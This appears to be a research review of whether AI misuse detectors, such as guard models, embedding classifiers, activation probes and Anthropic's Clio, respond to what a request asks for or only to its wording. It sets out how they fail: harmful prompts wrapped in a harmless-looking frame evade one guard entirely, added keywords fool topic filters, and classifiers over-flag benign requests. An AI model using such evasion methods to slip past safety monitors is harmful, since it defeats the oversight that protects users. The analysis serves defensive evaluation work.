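# Whether AI misuse detectors track what a request is for or what it looks like

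## The question, and how a request becomes a score

Companies that offer AI assistants screen users' requests so that the assistant will explain how to bake bread but decline to help with a poisoning. People cannot read every request, so software makes the first decision and often the only one. This report uses "detector" for any system that scores a request for harm. Some detectors, called guard models, are language models that a developer has trained to label text safe or unsafe. Others are small classifiers that work on the internal numbers of a larger model. Many detectors turn the request into a vector, a list of numbers, and measure where it lies relative to the vectors of requests that people have already labelled harmful. The dispute is over whether the vector's position reflects the use that an answer would serve, or the words, topic and sentence form that the request shares with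 the labelled examples.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) quotes the request "How to kill a Python process" as an example of harmless text with alarming vocabulary. It asks how to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language. A request for help defrauding an elderly relative, on the other hand, could be written in the polite vocabulary of household paperwork, with no violent or criminal words. Most readers would quickly see which request is harmful, but a system that reacted to the word "kill" would get both wrong.

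### Four things that "intent" runs together

People often say that a detector should recognise harmful intent, and they use "intent" to cover at least four different things. The first is the surface features of the text, such as its vocabulary, topic, sentence form, punctuation and tone. The second is the expressed request, which is the action the text asks for, as a careful reader would understand it. The third is intent in the strict sense, which is what the sender means to do with the answer. The fourth is authorisation, which is whether the sender has permission to do it.

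Two messages can easily have the same surface features and expressed request but differ in intent and authorisation. For example, two people may send the same question, word for word, about how a certain malicious program spreads, when one works for a hospital that the program has just hit and the other plans to release a modified copy. Intent and authorisation don't always go together either, since an employee with every permission may mean to leak what he finds, and a curious student with no permission may mean no harm.

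*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) expresses the verdict on a request as H = h(T, I, C), where H is the verdict (harmful or harmless), T is the text, I is the intent, and C is the context of use, which includes the sender's role, the target and the authorisation. Schwarz offers this as a conceptual relation, not one he has estimated. If the verdict depends on all three inputs, no function of the text alone can always get it right.

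A detector that reads only text can track surface features. In principle it can also track the expressed request, because a careful reader can recover that from the same text. It can pick up intent only where the sender states it or gives it away, and it cannot verify authorisation, which a text can claim but not prove. Schwarz therefore tests his detectors only on the expressed request, which is the reasonable standard for any system of this kind. In the question of whether such a detector tracks a request's use or its appearance, "use" has to mean the action that the text asks for.

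A detector can identify the requested action only from the words, so it cannot ignore wording. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test requests, makes harmful counterparts to harmless requests with the smallest edit possible. In the Python case, the edit replaces "a Python process" with "a person", which changes the action even though the word "kill" stays. The question is whether the score depends on the action the words together describe, or on features that merely tend to appear in harmful requests.

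### From text to vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each layer adds to the vector at every position both information from that position and earlier ones (a step called attention) and the output of a small neural network. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and it usually contains thousands of numbers.

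A request of twelve tokens therefore yields twelve activation vectors per layer, and a detector needs one vector for the whole request. It can average the vectors over all positions, or keep only the vector at the last position, which works because that position has been able to draw on everything before it. It can also take, for each component separately, the largest value that occurs anywhere in the request. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used two of these methods to fit a direction from harmless to harmful requests at the same layer of the same models. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests well, but they lay about 73 degrees apart. A model may therefore have no single harmfulness direction, only the direction that a given method recovers.

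An embedding is a vector from a similar model, which the developer trains to give similar texts vectors that lie close together. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, did this to make comparisons faster. The language model BERT could compare two sentences only by processing them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took some 50 million computations, or about 65 hours. With one stored vector per sentence, the same search took about 5 seconds. An operator screening requests can likewise compute the vectors of the known harmful examples once, then compare each new request with all of them with very little computation.

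Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that embedding models learn similarity from paraphrases, from pairs in which one sentence follows from another, and from search queries with matching documents, all of which reward literal meaning and shared topic. In their pilot study, the leading models did much better than a simple count of tokens on ordinary classification, but only slightly better on tasks that involved picking up implied meaning, a speaker's stance or social signals. This bears more on intent than on the expressed request, because somebody who asks plainly for help with a fraud has implied nothing.

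*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the expressed request. It uses triplets made up of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. A model passes on a triplet when the sentence and its paraphrase lie closer to each other than either lies to the distractor. Models trained as embedders almost always passed on a dataset in which the distractor mostly swaps one named thing for another. On a harder dataset they still did best when the main object of the description changed, and they struggled when the edit changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. None of these sentences is a request for help with anything harmful, so the result applies to misuse requests only by analogy. By that analogy, replacing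 a process with a person is the kind of edit models distinguish easily. Changing a request to detect a fraud into a request to commit one is closer to the hard kind, because the two requests can share their object and nearly all their vocabulary.

### From vector to score

The commonest way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

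The numerator multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When every vector is scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking by closeness gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

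Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that in certain linear models, cosine similarity depends on a technical choice made in training and in some cases is not even unique, so it can't be trusted to measure similarity. They also caution against relying on it in deep networks, but they don't prove that the same problem occurs there.

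Once requests can be compared, a detector can score a new one in several ways. It can take the cosine between the new request and the closest known harmful example. It can find the ten or so nearest labelled requests and count how many are harmful. It can group past requests into clusters and score the new request by the share of harmful requests in its cluster. It can measure the distance to the average harmful vector and to the average harmless one. Or a developer can train a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each component of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually use "probe" to mean a classifier of this sort applied to a language model's activations.

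The simplest linear probe needs hardly any training. One takes the average vector of the harmful examples, subtracts the average vector of the harmless ones, and scales the result to length 1. The score of a request x is how far it lies along that direction:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\|},\qquad s(x)=v\cdot x$$

This is the mean-difference direction, which both Schwarz and Llorente-Saguer use, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It is closely related to the distance method, because the squared distance to the harmless average minus the squared distance to the harmful average equals 2(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)·x plus a constant. Choosing the nearer average is therefore the same as setting a threshold along this direction.

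An invented example shows how such scores go wrong. Suppose a vector has only three components, each 0 or 1: whether the text contains alarming words, whether it has the sentence form typical of harmful requests, and whether the act it asks for is harmful. The known harmful example has all three, so its vector is (1,1,1). A harmless lookalike is (1,1,0), and a plainly worded harmful request with neither surface feature is (0,0,1). The cosine between the known example and the lookalike is 2/(√3·√2), or 0.82, while the cosine between the known example and the plainly worded request is 1/√3, or 0.58. The harmless request therefore ranks as more dangerous than the harmful one. Euclidean distance gives the same order, with the lookalike 1 away from the known example and the harmful request 1.41 away.

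The mean-difference direction does not necessarily help. If the harmful examples average (1,1,1) and the harmless ones are ordinary requests that average (0,0,0), the direction weights all three components equally, and the lookalike again scores higher than the quietly worded harmful request, 1.15 to 0.58. With the same formula and features, the ranking reverses if the developer instead uses lookalikes that average (1,1,0) as the harmless examples. The subtraction then leaves (0,0,1), so the lookalike scores 0 and the quietly worded harmful request scores 1.

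Real vectors do not have labelled components, but the example shows that a vector can contain information about the harmful act that the score does not use. The third component was present in all of these cases, so a bad score alone does not show that the representation lacks this information.

### Rankings, thresholds and rare events

The detector flags any request that scores above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

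Researchers usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarize a detector's performance in a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine at that detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1%.

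So a detector's performance at strict thresholds matters, and AUROC reveals little about it. Llorente-Saguer tested a deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.94. When he set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, it detected 30% of the harmful ones. In the invented traffic above, that would mean 30 real alarms and 999 false ones. Two of his own methods for fitting a direction had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but at the same 1% setting one detected about 80% of harmful requests and the other about 71%.

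Which rate is fixed first also matters. Llorente-Saguer fixes the false-alarm rate and then measures the detection rate. Schwarz instead scores 100 harmful requests that he kept out of the fitting and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of their scores, which gives roughly 95% detection on requests of that kind but leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. He then applies the same threshold to new requests, much as an operator would have to.

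### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from the same few collections of requests. Three of them, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist of harmful requests and are not fully independent of one another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, modelled their standard behaviours partly on AdvBench. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took about a tenth of their prompts directly from AdvBench, although they criticise it as repetitive because 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. If a detector trained on AdvBench does well on the other two, that shows only limited generalisation.

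The harmless requests usually come from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a dataset made to teach a small model to follow instructions, with no particular connection to safety. XSTest supplies harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) supplies real conversations, collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share them.

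| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions, written by a language model |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories: 400 in text (200 standard, 100 about copyright, 100 with accompanying context) and 110 with an image |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, specific enough to have checkable answers |
| Alpaca | 52,000 ordinary instructions, which a language model generated from 175 human-written examples |
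| XSTest | 250 harmless requests of ten types that resemble harmful ones in vocabulary, and 200 harmful contrasts |
| WildChat | About 1 million real conversations with ChatGPT, April 2023 to May 2024, in 68 languages |

WildChat also gives a rough idea of how rare harmful requests are. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns, compared with 0.01% in Alpaca. The tool categorized 88.5% of the flagged turns as sexual, which leaves about 0.7% of all turns for everything else. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of turns, and both tools flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand the turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were real cases, so each tool had missed many. A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because huge spikes in the daily counts suggest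 that some of the traffic isn't conversation.

### Shortcuts, and what would count as evidence

The general name for this worry in machine learning is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. An image classifier that seems to recognise cows may be recognising grass, in which case it fails on a cow at the beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from a number of hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this kind of error. If every cow in both sets stands on grass, a classifier that detects grass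 scores as well as one that detects cows. Distinguishing them requires images of cows without grass or grass without cows. The harmful and harmless collections above also offer shortcuts, some of them trivial. Llorente-Saguer strips the final punctuation mark from every prompt before fitting anything, because that mark alone is nearly enough to separate AdvBench from Alpaca.

High accuracy at telling AdvBench requests from Alpaca requests therefore doesn't show whether a detector tracks what a request is for or what it looks like. A detector probably tracks use if its score holds steady when the wording changes but the action doesn't, and moves when a small edit changes the action. Separating harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic with a single threshold would also be evidence that it tracks use. High scores for harmless requests with alarming words would suggest that it tracks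 appearance, as would low scores for harmful requests without such words. Wang and colleagues use a version of this test that replaces the harmful content of a request with something innocent and keeps the grammar and length. A detector that tracks use should then stop flagging the request.

They also compare their probes with a classifier that uses only short runs of words. Schwarz includes similar controls, TF-IDF classifiers, which use only weighted counts of words or characters. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, word counts were enough to pass the test, but the probe may not have relied on them. If the probe does well where the classifier fails, the probe must be using something more than those counts.

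A score can also reflect both the action requested and the topic. For example, a detector might score two pairs of requests on different topics, each with one harmful and one legitimate request. The harmful and legitimate requests score 0.9 and 0.7 in the first pair, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, so the score does carry information about the action. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 0.6 also flags the legitimate one at 0.7. Topic affects the scores more than the action does, and an operator who must use one threshold for everyone cannot correct for that.

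## Guards that compare a request with known harmful examples

A guard that screens by similarity needs an embedding model, a store of labelled examples and a threshold. It costs very little to run and is easy to update. If a new kind of misuse appears, a moderator can add an example of it, and the guard will start flagging similar requests at once, without retraining. When a user complains about a block, the operator can look up the stored example that caused it.

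These guards rely on harmful requests lying near other harmful requests and harmless ones lying further away. Their developers have tested the first assumption much more thoroughly than the second.

### Distance to the nearest examples

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, built a guard of this kind for a competition on detecting unsafe prompts in Arabic. They first tried a different design, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) trained on embeddings of 16,831 prompts, about 80% of them unsafe. It recognised 97% of unsafe prompts and 88% of safe ones in the development data, for an overall accuracy of 96%. It did much worse on the final test, where half of the 4,810 prompts were safe.

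AlDahoul and Zaki replaced their first model with a store of only unsafe examples. For each new prompt, the system finds the five nearest examples and flags the prompt if their average cosine similarity to it is above 0.55 (a cosine distance below 0.45). This version reached 84.7% accuracy on the test. Because they adopted it after seeing the first model's results on the same test, that figure may slightly overstate its accuracy.

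They attribute the first model's decline to the changed proportions of safe and unsafe prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation. A classifier that still recognised 97% of unsafe prompts and 88% of safe ones would have scored about 92.5% on an evenly split test. The replacement, which was meant to be an improvement, scored well below that, so the test prompts were probably also harder.

Four of this dataset's seven harm categories (self-harm, adult content, harassment and harm to others) contain safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. A system that stores only unsafe examples handles these safe prompts badly by design. A worried question about a friend's self-harm, for example, may lie close to unsafe prompts about self-harm, and the system has no safe examples to outweigh them.

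TikTok has a production system that compares new videos with known harmful ones. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it targets new harmful trends, which can spread before the company has enough labelled videos to retrain a classifier. Moderators or an algorithm pick "seed" videos from the trend, and the system scores each new upload by its highest cosine similarity to any seed.

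Liang and colleagues trained the specialized embedding model behind this on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed risk labels, to place videos with the same label close together and videos that merely looked alike far apart. On four moderation tasks, between 69% and 89% of its top 200 results were relevant. For a model trained on the same data with CLIP, which doesn't use the labels, the range was 9% to 56%. MoCo, another method without labels, reached 65% to 82%, so the labels account for only part of the gap between Liang and colleagues' model and the CLIP one.

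In the offline test, the system received 5% of the videos from each of 25 trends as seeds and had to find the rest among randomly chosen videos. Its AUROC was 0.996, against 0.853 for a conventional classifier. The gap was far wider in the area under the precision-recall curve (0.955 against 0.350), which drops sharply when many of the flagged videos are false alarms. Staff also checked three live trends by hand. The retrieval system found at least 95% of the videos in each, and the classifier found at most about 2%. Adding the system to TikTok's moderation raised the total number of actions by 10.32%, cut the cost of handling a trend by over 80%, and reduced the response time from about five days to one.

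The comparison favors the retrieval system, which had examples of each trend while the classifier had none, but TikTok is in the same position when a trend begins. A better reason for caution is that videos in a trend often imitate one another, so a trend is almost defined by resemblance. Misuse requests can also resemble one another when many people copy the same template, but a request that a fraudster writes from scratch has no shared template to match.

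### Classifiers trained on embeddings

A developer can instead train a classifier on the embeddings of both harmful and harmless examples, so that the harmless ones help set the boundary. This is less convenient, because a new example has no effect until the next training run and the classifier produces a score without showing which example matched.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) embeds each prompt with a 33-million-parameter model and passes the resulting 384 numbers to one of seven small classifiers. The embedding takes about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the fastest classifier adds about 2. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier figure of 255 milliseconds for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2, though on different hardware.

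They trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, which people wrote to provoke a model into misbehaving, and 13,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. They tested them on 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections and 2,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval. The harmful test prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because Ahmed and colleagues reworded 100 prompts to make 800 and expanded 315 Bengali prompts into another 800. The best classifier detected 95.9% of harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.990. Logistic regression detected 94.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4% at the default threshold of 0.25. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, logistic regression would correctly flag about 95 of them at those rates, along with about 5,400 harmless requests.

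Robustness tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their guard's embeddings don't capture intent, although they take its low number of false alarms as a sign that the embeddings capture intent and not just keywords. Harmful prompts followed by meaningless characters still received an average score of 0.79 out of 1, but harmful prompts inside a harmless-looking frame averaged 0.05, and the guard caught none of the 60 at its default threshold. A detector that tracked the requested action would have given these framed prompts high scores. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the frame moves the embedding into the region between the harmful and harmless clusters. Their system averages the vectors of all the tokens, so each harmless sentence probably pulls the result towards the harmless side, even though the request itself is unchanged.

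The size of the effect is uncertain. The scores are averages over separate groups of prompts, so the frame may not explain the whole difference, and some of the reported numbers conflict. Ahmed and colleagues report that most of the framed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023 and that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60, which can't both be true. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.25 would raise no false alarms. But the 95.2% precision they give for the same classifier implies that about one alarm in twenty was false.

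Embeddings do not always separate harmful from harmless text as well as they did in Reflex-Guard's test, where logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.984. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar collected 467,057 prompts, almost a quarter of them attempts to override the instructions of an application built on a language model. Logistic regression had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.64 on this task, depending on the embedding model, and their best classifier reached 0.76. The task differs from Reflex-Guard's, and the embedding models date from 2024 or earlier. An attempt to override instructions can also be about any topic, which may be why embeddings that group texts largely by topic did so poorly.

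A topic filter tests more directly how far individual words can move a score. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi wanted to stop people from asking unrelated questions of a Japanese chatbot about export controls. Their centroid filter averages the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions and refuses any question too far from that average. Their other filter, a support vector machine (SVM), is a linear classifier that learns from the same questions plus 86 off-topic ones and places its boundary where the gap between the two groups is widest.

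The researchers then added one to five randomly chosen export-control terms to the start of each of 336 off-topic questions. The extra terms don't change what is being requested, so a filter that tracked the request would still refuse it. The table shows the share of off-topic questions each filter refused.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
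| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |

In nine of the ten combinations of embedding model and filter design, the filter refused fewer questions with five added terms than with one. With four of the five embedding models, the SVM refused more questions than the centroid at every number of added terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is the more robust design, but on these questions that is true only with the fifth model.

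Even the centroid's perfect score is hard to interpret. Rzepka and colleagues used all of their on-topic questions to build the filters, and the test measured only how many off-topic questions each filter refused. A filter that refused everything would also score 100%. That extreme is unlikely because they set the threshold to maximise accuracy on the training questions, but we can't tell from the result how many new on-topic questions the filter would refuse.

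### Clustering summaries of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, and to look for misuse. Clio doesn't need a store of harmful examples. For each conversation, a Claude model writes a short answer to a fixed question, such as what the user is asking the assistant to do. Clio embeds this answer instead of the conversation, then groups the embeddings with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors. Claude gives each group a title and a description, and staff can look through the groups for anything suspicious.

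Clio embeds Claude's summary of a request, which leaves out much of the original wording. In one example, a user asks in broken English about the load on a graphics processor, and Claude's summary describes reducing that load while training a language model, without the user's spelling, grammar or tone. Clio therefore compares descriptions of what users ask for, and should group requests for the same thing together even when their wording is very different.

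Summarising removes irrelevant differences in wording, but which requests count as similar also depends on the question Claude is asked. If Claude is asked only for the topic, it could summarise both a request to detect a fraud and a request to commit one as "fraud". If it is asked for the task, the summaries will differ, but possibly by a single verb, and the results of Rizwan and colleagues suggest that an embedding model may still place them close together.

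It also makes the result depend on the summary, and Claude may misread slang or sarcasm, or repeat a false pretext as if it were the real task. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't be certain of a user's intent and may miss disguised misuse. In their main accuracy test, Clio recovered the correct category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. The categories were general topics, so the test shows little about whether Clio can separate harmful from legitimate requests within one topic.

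Clio found misuse by comparing many conversations. In one case it found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together, and removed them. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* also reports that Clio exposed a spam network whose individual queries did not necessarily break the rules. No detector could have found this harm in what a single request expressed, because the evidence was the resemblance between requests from different accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and this shared surface feature helped reveal the coordination.

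Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated conversations for concern on a scale of 1 to 5, and a cluster's average rating correlated at 0.71 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often flagged conversations in clusters that Claude found of little concern, including help with job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Many of these mistakes look like reactions to surface features, though the classifiers were compared with another model's judgement, not with human labels.

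An August 2026 update to Anthropic's original announcement, *Clio* (2024), records that the tool is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's newer guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), shows that wording still affects the clusters, though the wording is now Claude's. It warns that variation in how Claude describes a behaviour can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data will group it differently. Claude's descriptions also tend towards the most harmful interpretation, partly because the instructions for writing them slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. For example, Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

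Clustering also can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treat a suspicious cluster as a lead for staff to investigate, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone. The method is slower than a plain embedding guard because a language model has to summarize every conversation, but the cost is low. Tamkin and colleagues estimate $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the summaries.

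### How easy the harmless examples were

The high scores of the TikTok system and Reflex-Guard show that harmful items tend to resemble other harmful items more than a random sample of everything else. A detector could get such scores by tracking either topic and phrasing or what a request is for. The same is true of a high score at telling AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts.

TikTok's harmless videos were a random sample, which will seldom include news reports about the trend or videos warning people against it, the harmless videos most likely to lie close to the seeds. The Arabic competition came closer to a hard test because some of its safe prompts shared a subject with unsafe ones. Its guard was much less accurate than Reflex-Guard, but AlDahoul and Zaki give only overall figures for the final test, so it isn't clear whether its errors were on those safe prompts.

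Reflex-Guard's harmless prompts included some about sensitive subjects, such as historical violence and medical problems. Ahmed and colleagues cite these as evidence that the embeddings capture intent, but a single false-alarm rate for all the harmless prompts can't support that claim. If 100 of the 2,000 harmless test prompts were about sensitive subjects, a guard that flagged all of them and no other harmless ones would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, slightly lower than the 5.4% they report.

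## What the datasets allow a detector to learn

The commonly used collections of harmful and harmless requests differ from each other in punctuation, phrasing, format and source, so a detector can score almost perfectly on them without representing harm. An audit checks the data for these differences.

### A single punctuation mark

The simplest difference is the final punctuation mark, which Llorente-Saguer strips from every prompt. Before he does, every AdvBench request in his copies of the data ends in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca instructions end in any punctuation mark. A classifier that checks only for a final mark separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. The same classifier would do no better than guessing at telling HarmBench from Alpaca, because none of his HarmBench requests end in punctuation. These percentages may differ in other copies of the collections.

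With the marks removed, the better of his two methods still separated unseen AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions with an average AUROC of 0.992, or 0.961 when HarmBench requests replaced the AdvBench ones. Those directions therefore did not depend on the full stop. A probe trained on the unedited text might still have used it, and removing one known difference leaves any unnoticed ones in place.

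### Repeated phrases and near-copies

The harmful collections also differ in vocabulary. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and the standard part of HarmBench, leaving out function words and common instructions such as "write". Openly criminal expressions such as "commit identity theft" were unusually common. Some of the phrases, such as "without getting caught", contain no alarming word but make a bad purpose clear when they appear in a request for help.

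Golchin and Wetter argue that real wrongdoers seldom write this way, citing earlier literature on how attackers behave rather than comparing the datasets with a sample of real misuse. Even if the phrases were realistic, they would be a problem, because ordinary instructions rarely contain them and a detector can separate the two sets by noticing them. This may be why classifiers that only count words match probes on some tests. Golchin and Wetter also report that models that refused nearly all of the original requests comply with most of them when such phrases are absent.

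They then measured repetition by embedding every request with a Sentence-BERT model and computing the cosine similarity of every pair within a dataset. They called a request unique if its similarity to every other request in the dataset was below a given threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench. At 0.85, 84% of its requests were unique, compared with 96.5% of a mathematics sample of the same size.

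An embedding model may place two requests close together because they share an opening and sentence form, even if they ask for different acts. AdvBench requests are short and often start alike, while a school mathematics problem usually tells a story with its own people and objects. The 11% figure therefore probably understates how many distinct acts AdvBench covers. Similar phrasing is less likely to account for the figures at 0.95 and 0.99, which fit the complaint by Souly and colleagues that AdvBench is repetitive. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 remained.

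If AdvBench is split randomly into training and test requests, these copies make the test much too easy. Many test requests will have a near-copy in the training set, so a detector can catch them by recognising the copy, even if it has learned nothing about harm. The problem also reaches well beyond the two datasets. Golchin and Wetter count over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four important collections derived from them.

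*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector on 16 public benchmarks, groups near-duplicates and keeps each group on one side of the train-test split. It reports the results beside those of an ordinary split to show how much the copies helped. But requests from one collection can also share a format or style without being copies, and grouping duplicates does not remove the advantage a detector gets from that similarity.

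### Leaving out a whole dataset

The stricter test is to keep an entire dataset out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Only AdvBench and HarmBench, with 920 samples in total, consist of plain harmful requests. The benchmark also includes jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email), and attempts to make a model reveal a secret password.

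Fomin trained a linear probe on the last-layer activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last position of the user's message. He first tested it by ordinary cross-validation, which splits all the samples at random into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The training and test sets therefore both contained samples from every dataset. The probe's AUROC was 0.996.

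In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, he trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. (He merged two password datasets for this, which left 17.) The AUROC over all the resulting scores was 0.912, so the chance that a random malicious sample ranks below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap was similar or larger for three other models.

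| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap reported, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, more than rounding can explain, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

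All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so the scores did not predict which would do worse on unfamiliar data, or that some failures would be complete. For example, when one dataset of prompt injections was left out of training, the probe on Llama detected 98.9% of that dataset and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of it.

One reason for the high cross-validation scores is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless samples. A probe that can identify such a dataset can label its samples correctly without detecting harm. But this can't be the only reason, because there was also a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both.

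The Enron dataset, which contains 10,000 ordinary business emails, all harmless, gives the clearest sign that the probe relies on a surface feature. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of held-out Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Two of the other datasets contain emails with hidden instructions, and almost all of their samples are malicious. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data therefore carried attacks, and the probe probably learned to associate the email format itself with attacks.

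Among plain harmful requests, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each dataset was left out. Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench, but that measure doesn't depend on a threshold, and he used only the 200 standard requests. Fomin's 42.8% is the detection rate at a fixed threshold on all 400 text requests, half of which concern copyright or come with an accompanying passage. A request to reproduce a copyrighted text has little in common with AdvBench requests in either wording or harm, so a probe could miss it for either reason.

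When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on either dataset had evidently helped the probe detect requests from the other. He attributes this to how close the two datasets are in activation space, which fits their shared origin.

The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 does not measure how much the probes relied on shortcuts. Part of it may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which need not be on the same scale. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. More importantly, leaving out a dataset removes its distinctive format, but it can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of harm. A detector that used no shortcuts might still fail to classify an attempt to extract a password as an attack if it had never been trained on one. An AUROC of 0.912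 is also far above chance, so much of what the probes learned carried over to new datasets. On one of the mixed datasets, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

### Features that depend on one dataset

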